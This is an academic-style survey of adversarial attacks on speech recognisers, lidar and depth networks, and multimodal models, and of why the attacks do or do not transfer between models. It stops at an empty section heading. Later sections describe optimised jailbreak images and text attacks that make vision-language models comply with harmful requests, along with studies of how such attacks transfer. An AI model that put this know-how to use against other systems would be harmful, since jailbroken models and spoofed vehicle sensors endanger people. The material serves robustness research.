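# Adversarial attacks on audio, lidar and depth sensing, and whether attacks found in vision carry over to them

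## How the sensors work, how vision is attacked, and what "transfer" can mean

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers first studied such inputs mainly on images. After a slight change to a photograph's pixels, a classifier that had labelled the object correctly would mislabel it, often with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, still found comparatively little work on sound. Since then researchers have attacked speech recognisers, the object detectors that process laser measurements in self-driving vehicles, networks that estimate depth, and models that accept several kinds of input at once.

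Each kind of input is called a modality. Most of the attack algorithms, defences and measurement practices in this field come from vision. Whether they carry over to a microphone or a laser scanner depends first on the data those sensors produce.

### What each sensor records and what the model receives

A camera outputs a grid of pixels, usually with 8 bits per colour value, so each value has one of 256 levels. A vision model receives that grid more or less unchanged.

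A microphone records sound pressure over time as a waveform, which is a long list of numbers. The speech recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 16,000 of these numbers per second, each a signed 16-bit value. Few recognisers work on the raw list. This one first cuts the sound into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into a description of its frequencies. A common description of this kind is the spectrogram, a picture-like table of sound energy by time and frequency. For each frame, the recogniser's neural network then outputs a probability for each letter, and a search turns those probabilities into a sentence.

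Lidar measures distance with laser light. The most common automotive kind sends out a pulse of a few nanoseconds and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice, so Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, gives the range as

$$d = \frac{c \cdot t}{2}$$

with $c$ the speed of light and $t$ the delay. One nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 centimetres. The device sweeps its beam across the field of view and combines each range with the direction of the beam, which yields one point in space. The set of all these points is the point cloud, and an object detector receives that set.

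The timing circuit in most of these lidars records when the light detector's voltage crosses a threshold, which Guo puts at five times the background noise. Any light strong enough to push the voltage past that threshold counts as an echo. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) mentions interference from strong sunlight and the beams of other lidars. This sensitivity to outside light also allows spoofing, in which an attacker sends the sensor a false signal that it records as a real measurement.

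Other lidars emit light continuously. One design varies the brightness of the beam at a frequency $f_M$ and measures the phase lag $\Delta\varphi$ of the returning wave; *Midinfrared Semiconductor Photonics* (2025) gives the distance as $d = c\,\Delta\varphi/(4\pi f_M)$. Because phase repeats after a full cycle, distances that differ by $c/(2f_M)$, or five metres at 30 MHz, give the same reading. Another design sweeps the laser's frequency at a known rate $\gamma$ and calculates the delay from the frequency difference between outgoing and returning light, $t = \Delta f/\gamma$. This frequency-modulated lidar also measures the target's velocity, and according to Guo, background light and interference from other devices do not affect it.

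Depth can also come from ordinary cameras. In a stereo pair, two cameras a known distance $B$ apart photograph the same scene, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. The shift, in pixels, is the disparity. With focal length $f$, also in pixels, the depth is

$$Z = \frac{f \cdot B}{\text{disparity}}$$

With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 35 pixels means a depth of 10 metres, and a disparity of 7 pixels means 50. Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) point out in *Stereopagnosia* that geometry alone determines a point's depth from the two images, provided that the surface has enough texture and appears in both. On a blank wall, any disparity fits equally well, so a stereo network relies on what it learned in training. Estimating depth from a single image is harder in principle because infinitely many scenes could have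 produced the same photograph, so the network has to rely on its training across the whole image.

Active depth cameras emit their own light. *Kinect Range Sensing* (Sarbolandi, Lefloch and Kolb, 2015) compares two generations of Microsoft's Kinect. The first projects a fixed pattern of infrared dots and computes depth from how far the pattern shifts, using stereo triangulation with a projector in place of one camera. The second lights the whole scene with modulated infrared light and measures phase, like the continuous-wave lidar above. It uses three frequencies to resolve the ambiguity caused by the phase repeating with distance. Both produce a depth map, a grid with one distance per pixel. Neither is exact, and for the first Kinect the paper cites an analysis that put the systematic error below about 3 centimetres, growing with distance and towards the edge of the image.

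### The attacks that vision researchers built

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the parameters of the model. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the output is. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

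$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any input value, in the units of that input. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

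A single step assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way, which in a deep network it does not. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

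Here $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the set. For each of a handful of test images, they started the search from 100,000 random points and ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would reach a much higher loss.

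Both methods compute a fresh change for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed change $v$ that works on most images. It has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition caps the size of $v$ at $\xi$; the second requires $v$ to change the label given by the classifier $\hat{k}$ on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. The algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change an image's label, it adds the smallest extra change that does so, then shrinks $v$ back to within the cap. With a cap of 10 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the resulting perturbations changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of images not used to compute them, depending on the network. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial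 Attack* (2021) reports that this cap, 10/255 for images scaled from 0 to 1, has become a popular choice in vision.

All of this happens in a data file. If someone prints an adversarial picture and photographs it, the angle, the lighting and the noise of the camera alter it again, and the effect often disappears. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered by building those alterations into the optimisation. They choose a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations, changes of light and the rendering of a 3D object from a random viewpoint, and look for the input $x'$ that maximises

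$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')) - \lambda \cdot d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

The first term rewards the attacker's chosen wrong label, averaged over the conditions. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises visible difference, measured on the transformed input that reaches the classifier. The group 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed this way and took 100 photographs of it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of them, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in 2. The method worked less well on a baseball meant to pass for an espresso, which did so in 59 photographs.

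Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up invisibility. They print a conspicuous sticker $p$ and optimise it over random images $x$, positions $l$ and transformations $t$:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes the sticker into the image and $\hat{y}$ is the label they want. A classifier that reported "banana" with 97% confidence for a photograph of a tabletop reported "toaster" with 99% once the sticker lay on the table. There is no small $\varepsilon$ here at all. What the attacker economises on is the area of the sticker, and against a model that he cannot inspect he needs a larger one.

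### What the attacker knows, wants and can touch

Mądry and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness is meaningless until the set $S$ is fixed, because $S$ formally defines what the attacker can do. This set is part of the threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can only query the target or prepare the input on their own model, called a surrogate. A targeted attack has to force one chosen output, while an untargeted attack only has to cause an error. How much these goals differ depends on the task. Carlini and Wagner note that untargeted attacks on speech recognisers are seldom of interest, since a misspelt word in the transcript does little to help an attacker. On a road, however, any sufficiently wrong distance estimate could matter.

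It also matters where an attack enters the system. Carlini and Wagner gave their altered sound files directly to the recogniser, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) separate physical attacks on the sensor hardware from adversarial manipulation of the sensor's data in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on vehicles. They warn that success against one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle as a whole. An error in one sensor must still persist after the system combines data from other sensors, tracks objects over time and plans the route.

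### Meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use the word for several different things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

Method transfer means that an attack algorithm from vision works when someone runs it afresh on another modality. In an early example, Carlini and Wagner applied the optimisation approach of image attacks to speech. They had to compute gradients back through the conversion to frequencies, and to replace the loss because the output is a sentence rather than one label from a list. In a white-box setting, they chose ten wrong transcriptions at random for each of 100 recordings and obtained every one exactly. The attack used nothing computed on an image. A perturbation for a photograph could not be added to a waveform, because the two have different shapes.

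Model-to-model transfer means that an adversarial example made on one model also fools another model of the same modality. A black-box attacker who uses a surrogate model relies on this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation on VGG-19, where it changed 77.8% of labels. Applied unchanged to five other image classifiers, it changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of their labels, with the highest figure on VGG-16, a close relative. Transfer can be asymmetric. The perturbation made on GoogLeNet changed only 39.8% of labels on VGG-19, while the one made on VGG-19 changed 53.6% on GoogLeNet.

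In a cross-modal effect, altering one modality's input to a single multimodal model changes how the model handles content or tasks in another modality. Many such models contain a multimodal encoder, which maps images, sounds and other inputs to vectors in a common space, so that a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking end up close together. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who added imperceptible changes to a sound or an image. These changes shifted the input's position in the common space and caused systems that relied on that space to produce wrong images, audio or text.

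Defences raise a parallel question. The standard defence in vision is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues express it as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training against it. The formula isn't specific to images, so it can also be used on sound or point clouds, given a set $S$ and a gradient. The effect on accuracy may vary by task, though. This training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs in image classification and in depth estimation from single images, but Wong and colleagues found no such loss when they trained stereo networks on adversarial image pairs.

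### How close each modality is to vision

Estimating depth from camera images is the closest case to image classification, since the network receives the same kind of input and only the output differs. Wong and colleagues applied the gradient sign method to three stereo networks with almost no change to the formula. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the share of wrong pixels in the output of one network, PSMNet, rose from 3.27% to 97.33%. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (2024) reports that noise computed on a network for a different vision task also causes errors in stereo networks. Depth maps from active cameras are grids, like images, but each number in the grid is a distance.

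A spectrogram is enough like an image that a network built for pictures can process it. But moving a sound up the frequency axis makes it a higher sound, whereas moving a cat up a picture doesn't change what it is. An attacker outside the computer also can't edit the spectrogram directly and has to change the waveform instead. Since neighbouring frames usually overlap, many altered spectrograms don't correspond to any possible sound.

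Waveforms and point clouds differ most from images. A waveform has one dimension and thousands of values per second. A point cloud has no grid, the order of its points carries no meaning, and their number varies from one scan to the next. An attacker can add or delete points as well as move them, but image attacks can't add or delete pixels because a photograph always has the same number of them.

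This ranking concerns the form of the data. Whether it predicts how well attacks carry over is something that only experiments can settle.

### Why equal budgets are not equal disturbances

Comparing modalities requires a common scale, and the easiest choice is to reuse the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ from vision. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies the same budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to six modalities, including images, audio and point clouds. The 255 is the maximum value of an 8-bit pixel and has no particular meaning for other kinds of data, so what the budget amounts to there depends on how the experimenter scaled the data. The conversions below are simple arithmetic for some plausible scalings.

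| Input | Value scaled to 1 | What 2/255 amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit image | brightest pixel | 2 brightness levels out of 255 |
| 16-bit waveform, speech that peaks at full scale | largest storable value | 257 steps, 42 dB below the speech |
| 16-bit waveform, speech that peaks at a tenth of full scale | largest storable value | 257 steps, 22 dB below the speech |
| Point cloud of a chair | radius of 0.5 m | 4 mm |
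| Point cloud of a car | radius of 2.5 m | 2 cm |
| Lidar scan of a street | range of 100 m | 78 cm |

A change of two brightness levels is invisible, but a shift of 78 centimetres in every direction destroys the shape of a pedestrian, and missing one after that is not evidence that a detector is fragile. The shifts in the three point-cloud rows differ by a factor of 200 under the same $\varepsilon$.

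A ranking of modalities at equal budgets is therefore hard to interpret. At 2/255, the accuracy of UniBind, one of the encoders that Liao and colleagues tested, fell by 95.11% on an image benchmark, 89.09% on an audio benchmark and 100% on a point-cloud benchmark. They describe non-visual inputs as especially vulnerable, but here accuracy fell more on images than on audio, and scaling the audio differently could widen that gap or reverse it. The experiment does establish the weaker claim that all three encoders break under attack at that setting.

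Carlini and Wagner used a measure made for sound. They compared the loudest value of the perturbation with the loudest value of the recording, in decibels:

$$dB_x(\delta) = dB(\delta) - dB(x), \qquad dB(x) = \max_i \, 20 \log_{10}(x_i)$$

Their first attack had a mean distortion of −31 dB, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. The perturbation's peak was therefore about 3% of the speech's peak, close to what 8/255 would give for a recording at full scale. Unlike a fixed $\varepsilon$, this measure adapts to quiet recordings. However, it compares only peaks, so it doesn't account for the pauses between words, where a hiss that speech would drown out may be quite audible.

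Goodfellow and colleagues suggest another yardstick, the precision of the sensor. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes too small for the sensor or file format to register. That limit is 1/255 of the range for an 8-bit image, and 256 times finer for 16-bit sound. For the first Kinect, the camera's own systematic error can exceed a shift of a centimetre or two. The number of input values also matters, because many tiny changes can add up inside a model (the linearity argument). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, against 16,000 in a second of speech, so an attacker with the same $\varepsilon$ can change far more values in the image.

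The outcomes, like the budgets, are hard to compare. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as a success only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly. Wong and colleagues counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than three pixels and more than 5%. For the example cameras above, a three-pixel error turns a distance of 10 metres into 10.9 and a distance of 50 metres into 87.5.

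A control with random noise is more useful than any conversion. Wong and colleagues added random noise to their stereo images at the same budgets as their attacks, and the error stayed roughly constant. The damage at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ therefore came from the direction of the change, not its size. The same control can be used for sound and point clouds. Without it, a high success rate may only mean that the budget was too large.

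Lidar poses a further difficulty because "imperceptible" has no obvious meaning when no person looks at the point cloud. A better limit is what a real sensor could return. An attacker who changes only the delay of an echo can move a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways. A budget that lets all three coordinates of every point vary freely therefore includes many point clouds that this attacker could not produce.

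## Theory: why an attack should or should not carry over

Theories of adversarial examples have different implications for method transfer and model-to-model transfer. If models of every modality share the weakness that image attacks exploit, the attack algorithms should work wherever an attacker can compute a gradient. Whether a finished adversarial example fools a second model depends on what the two models have in common. Even models that give identical outputs for every input can represent those inputs internally in incompatible ways.

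### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear model, which multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and sums the products. An attacker who may change every value by at most $\varepsilon$ does best by adding $\varepsilon$ where the weight is positive and subtracting it where the weight is negative. The output then moves by

$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

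where $\eta$ is the change, $n$ the number of input values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The budget stays the same however many values there are, but the effect grows in proportion to their number.

With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the attack shifts the output by about 1,181 times the average weight for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and by about 125 times for one second of sound at 16 kHz. Random noise of the same size shifts the output much less, because its signs are random and most contributions cancel. If all weights are equally large, the typical shift from noise is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, so the attack's shift is $\sqrt{n}$ times larger.

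| Input | Values | Shift under attack, in average weights | Typical shift under random noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 1,181 | 3.0 | 388 |
| One second of sound at 16 kHz | 16,000 | 125 | 1.0 | 126 |
| Ten seconds of sound at 16 kHz | 160,000 | 1,255 | 3.1 | 400 |
| Point cloud of 1,024 points | 3,072 | 24 | 0.4 | 55 |

The attacker's advantage is smaller for a short sound or a small point cloud than for an image, but it is large in every row, and the sum does not depend on the inputs being pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that a purely linear model is enough for the attack to work. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of attacked ones at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

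However, a larger number of input values does not necessarily make a model easier to attack. Recording the same second of sound at 48 kHz instead of 16 kHz triples the number of values, but a linear model that gives the same output for the same sound then needs weights about a third as large, so $\sum |w_i|$ stays roughly the same. The attacker exploits that sum, which depends on what the model has learned as well as on the file format.

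High dimension also makes an attack possible but does not guarantee it. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change can flip a linear classifier's decision if $|w \cdot x|$ is much smaller than the length of $w$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $x$ is the input. This is very likely in high dimensions if $w$ and $x$ are unrelated. But training relates them, and a classifier that separates its classes by a wide margin can resist such changes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from adversarial examples.

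Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the explanation to hold, because designers choose nearly linear units that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose output consists of many linear pieces. If the explanation were literally right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but a weaker version could survive, since many short pieces with similar slopes still add up to a large change.

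Networks for speech and point clouds use largely the same nearly linear units as image classifiers, so whatever remains of the argument should apply to them too. It would not apply to every model. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points in the input space. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. The drawback is that such networks generalise poorly.

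The same view could explain why attacks transfer between models. If networks trained on one task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, a change aligned with one network's weights will roughly align with another's. The group used a deep network to make adversarial digits and tested them on two shallow models, a linear classifier and a radial basis function network. When the deep network and the shallow model being compared both erred, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong label 84.6% of the time, against 54.3% for the radial basis function network. The group claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the errors that carry over.

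### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

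$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature can be predictive but fragile. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use such features whenever they improve it.

To show that they exist, the group added small adversarial perturbations to training images to make a standard classifier report a wrong class, then relabelled each image with that class. Nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. The group trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. When the wrong classes had been picked at random, it reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet. Classifiers trained normally scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

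The group acknowledges that a little of that accuracy could come from visible features that leaked into the random labels. A second version of the experiment rules this out by using a fixed rule to derive the wrong label from the original class, so a model relying on visible content would learn to answer wrongly. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran that does not.

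The definitions apply to any input space, but the set $\Delta(x)$ differs between modalities, and so do the features that count as fragile. For example, a lidar detector might rely on the exact sideways position of a few points. That feature is fragile if the attacker can move every coordinate freely, but it may be robust if the attacker can only delay echoes, which moves points only along the beam.

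These experiments used only images, so they do not establish whether speech or point clouds also contain many fragile features. There is some theoretical reason to expect them. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with normally distributed inputs and proved that, for a fixed total variance, the loss from an attack is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. In directions where the data vary little, even a slight difference between the classes is informative, and a slight perturbation can reverse that difference. Speech varies very unevenly, with much more energy at low frequencies than at high ones. Repeating the relabelling experiment on recordings would test directly for fragile features.

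This account also predicts transfer, since separately trained models should learn many of the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled set made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from ResNet-50.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained classifiers transfer better than those made on standard ones, and suggested that robust features are more universal. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to, and found that the overlap was close to zero between standard classifiers but consistently positive between adversarially trained ones. Transfer followed the same pattern. Shared fragile features may explain why some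 attacks transfer, but standard models evidently share fewer of them than the theory suggests.

### Shared inputs and private representations

The argument that transfer has limits came from an experiment on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised images that made such a model comply with harmful requests, but the images seldom worked on other models. By contrast, attacks on image classifiers and text attacks on language models do transfer. The abstract on the site of MATS, a research training programme, mentions partial success between models with identical pretraining and initialisation, and between training checkpoints of a single model.

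Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks can transfer between models if they target data that all the models receive in the same form. They argue that attacks on a model's representation, the list of numbers into which it converts an input, transfer only if the two models' representations line up geometrically.

Their proof uses a model $f$ that converts an input $x$ into $H$ numbers $\phi(x)$ and combines these with weights $w$. A second model $\tilde f$ computes the same function with transformed internals, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix:

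$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

The transformations cancel, because $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^{T} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x) = f(x)$. This holds for every input, so an attack that replaces $x$ with $x + \delta$ has exactly the same effect on both models.

Now let the attacker add $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The second model's output is

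$$\tilde w \cdot \big(\tilde\phi(x) + \delta\big) = w \cdot \phi(x) + w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

so it changes by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. The two changes agree for every $\delta$ only if $Q^{T}w = w$, which an arbitrary $Q$ won't satisfy.

To see how badly the attack fails, Gupta and colleagues let $Q$ be a random rotation or reflection. The best attack of length $\varepsilon$ on the first model points along $w$. The share of its effect that survives on the second is the transfer ratio

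$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

with $\theta$ the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Since the rotation is random, $Qw$ points in a random direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1 in $H$ dimensions. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/H$. The mean of $R$ is zero and its variance is $1/H$. The paper also derives

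$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr\big(|R| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-(H-1)t^2/2}$$

Several of the language models the group tested have $H = 4096$. For these, the average of $|R|$ is about 0.012, so roughly an eightieth of the effect carries over. The chance that a tenth or more carries over is at most $2e^{-20.475}$, which is below 3 in a billion. $R$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so half the time the perturbation pushes the second model slightly away from the error the attacker wants.

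### Tests on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, differing only in their random seed. Each reached about 95% accuracy. They then chose 20 images of one class and optimised a single perturbation to make classifiers report another chosen class, using one, three, five or seven of the networks at once. They applied the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four internal layers, and tested it on networks they had not optimised it on.

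Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers worked on the original networks but mostly failed on the new ones. Some first-layer perturbations did carry over, possibly because the networks' representations had diverged less by that point. Neither a larger perturbation budget nor attacking more networks at once improved transfer, though the larger budget did strengthen the attack on the original networks.

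The contrast is clear, but the limits on the perturbations were large, from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If the pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit would allow a change of 64 brightness levels out of 255, far more than the 10/255 common for universal perturbations in vision. A change that large can add visible traces of the target class to the picture, which any competent classifier would detect. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the claim about internal layers than for the transfer of barely visible pixel changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also reports that representation-space attacks failed to transfer between ImageNet classifiers.

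For language models, the group compared attacks made of ordinary text with attacks on the continuous vectors that a model computes from text. They tested eight models in three sets. Models in the same set used vectors of the same length, so an attack could be passed between them unchanged. The vector attacks overwhelmingly failed on other models. Their success on the original model also varied considerably from run to run, which the group acknowledges as a limit on its conclusions. For text attacks, the group relied on earlier work by Zou and colleagues showing that these can transfer.

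A second experiment tested the theorem's condition. The group fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter model on three datasets and saved it at intervals, which gave 13 closely related models including the original. Vector attacks transferred consistently among the models the group tested, and many harmed the new model as much as the one they were made for.

The group then measured how alike the models' representations were. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the vectors that two models produce for the same input. It was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. The second measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among many inputs. If the rows of the matrices $A$ and $B$ hold the two models' vectors for the same inputs,

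$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\text{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(KK)\,\text{Tr}(LL)}}, \qquad K = AA^{T}, \quad L = BB^{T}$$

CKA exceeded 0.99 for fine-tuned pairs and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent pairs. Some pairs were therefore almost identical by this measure even though attacks failed to carry over between them.

The theorem explains why that can happen. If $B$ is a rotated copy of $A$, so that $B = AQ$, then $L = AQQ^{T}A^{T} = K$ and CKA equals 1, although a representation-space attack almost never works after the rotation. Cosine similarity, unlike CKA, is sensitive to the rotation, and it was the better guide here to whether attacks transfer.

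### Images in vision-language models

The last tests used 16 vision-language models from a research collection called Prismatic. In their adapter design, a pretrained vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small trained network called a projector converts these into vectors the language model can accept, and the language model writes the answer. Gupta and colleagues optimised a text attack on two models at a time and tested it on the other 14.

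A single attack could succeed on every test request to one model and on none to another. Attacks tended to work better on models that shared a language model with the two original models, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference. None of the models received an image in this experiment, so it mainly confirms that text attacks transfer between language models, with or without a vision encoder attached.

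It is less obvious why an attack through an image should count as an attack on a representation. Two vision-language models that open the same file receive the same pixels, so the image is shared data by the proof's definition. Gupta and colleagues reply that text is the real data for such a model, and that an image acts more like a direct disturbance of the language model's internal activity, since each model's projector translates it differently. This is an analogy, and the theorem does not establish it.

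An adversarial image can transfer between two systems even if they use different internal vectors. Write a vision-language model as $g(P(x))$, where $P$ turns pixels into vectors and $g$ is the language model. Suppose a second system uses rotated vectors, $Q^{-1}P(x)$, and a language model that undoes the rotation. Both systems compute the same function, so an adversarial image transfers perfectly. Transfer fails when the two systems respond differently to the altered pixels. This can happen when training made them agree on ordinary images but left their behaviour on other images undetermined.

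The measurements suggest that the models diverge at the projector. For 100 test images, no two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but models that shared a language model had very similar vectors in the last layer. The group then skipped the vision encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, and these attacks transferred. This is hard to reconcile with the failure of vector attacks between independent language models, unless the language models in this second test were closely related. Since these vectors are not images, an attacker who can only upload a picture could not use them directly.

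The paper lists further limits. Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, and the similarity measures are heuristics. The experiments covered only adapter designs, not models trained on images and text together from the start, although the paper notes that most of the largest models work that way. The researchers suspect that such models also represent images in incompatible ways. The paper also cites adversarial images that do transfer between vision-language models. Some of them change the visible meaning of the picture, and others aim at one specific output rather than at compliance with any harmful request.

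Work on text suggests that the line between data and representation is less sharp than the theorem makes it. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* examined 33 text attacks on 20 openly available models. Attacks transferred more often between models with similar representations, and transfer increased when the researchers deliberately made one model more similar to another by training it on harmless material. Text is shared data, so the theorem gives no reason to expect similar representations to matter for models that compute the same function. Real models compute different functions, however, and models with similar representations probably compute similar functions.

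### Sound and lidar through an adapter

Developers can connect an audio or lidar encoder to a language model in the same way as a vision encoder. Gupta and colleagues did not test any such system, so what follows is inference. If the projector is what blocks transfer, then a recording or lidar scan optimised to make one model follow any harmful instruction should rarely work on another model with a separately trained projector. Text attacks on these models should transfer as they do between other models. The projector does not protect against a white-box attacker, who can compute gradients through it.

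The prediction weakens if the systems share parts. Training a good audio encoder is expensive, so several products may well use the same one. An attacker could then make that encoder represent a harmless sound as an alarm, and every projector built on it would receive the false representation. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found a strong association between shared pretraining and transfer, and concluded that transfer depends more on the pair of models than on the attack or the target alone. Shared parts or pretraining, or a more general similarity, would have to explain the reported transfer between ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two encoders that process sound.

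For models without an adapter, such as a speech recogniser or a lidar detector that works alone, the theory instead implies that attacks ought to transfer. All speech recognisers receive the same waveform, so attacks on it are data-space attacks. Yet researchers have repeatedly failed to transfer attacks between speech recognisers. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees transfer only between models that compute the same function everywhere, because two recognisers that agree on clear speech may disagree about altered speech. But then a shared input format is at most a necessary condition, and the theory cannot predict which data-space attacks will transfer.

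Evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) studied models that take graphs, or networks of linked items, from many domains and convert their data into one common space. Most of the conversion layers were no more fragile than an ordinary graph network under a directed change to the representation, but one collapsed at a fifth of the budget. An attacker who could change only the input broke three of the six models. Whether the layer that joins modalities is fragile thus seems to depend on the individual design.

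*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* suggests that mismatched internal interfaces are a natural defence. If so, that defence depends on the attacker's lack of access. The study of deepfake detectors found that keeping the model and its training data secret does not stop an attacker who can probe the target.

### Converging representations

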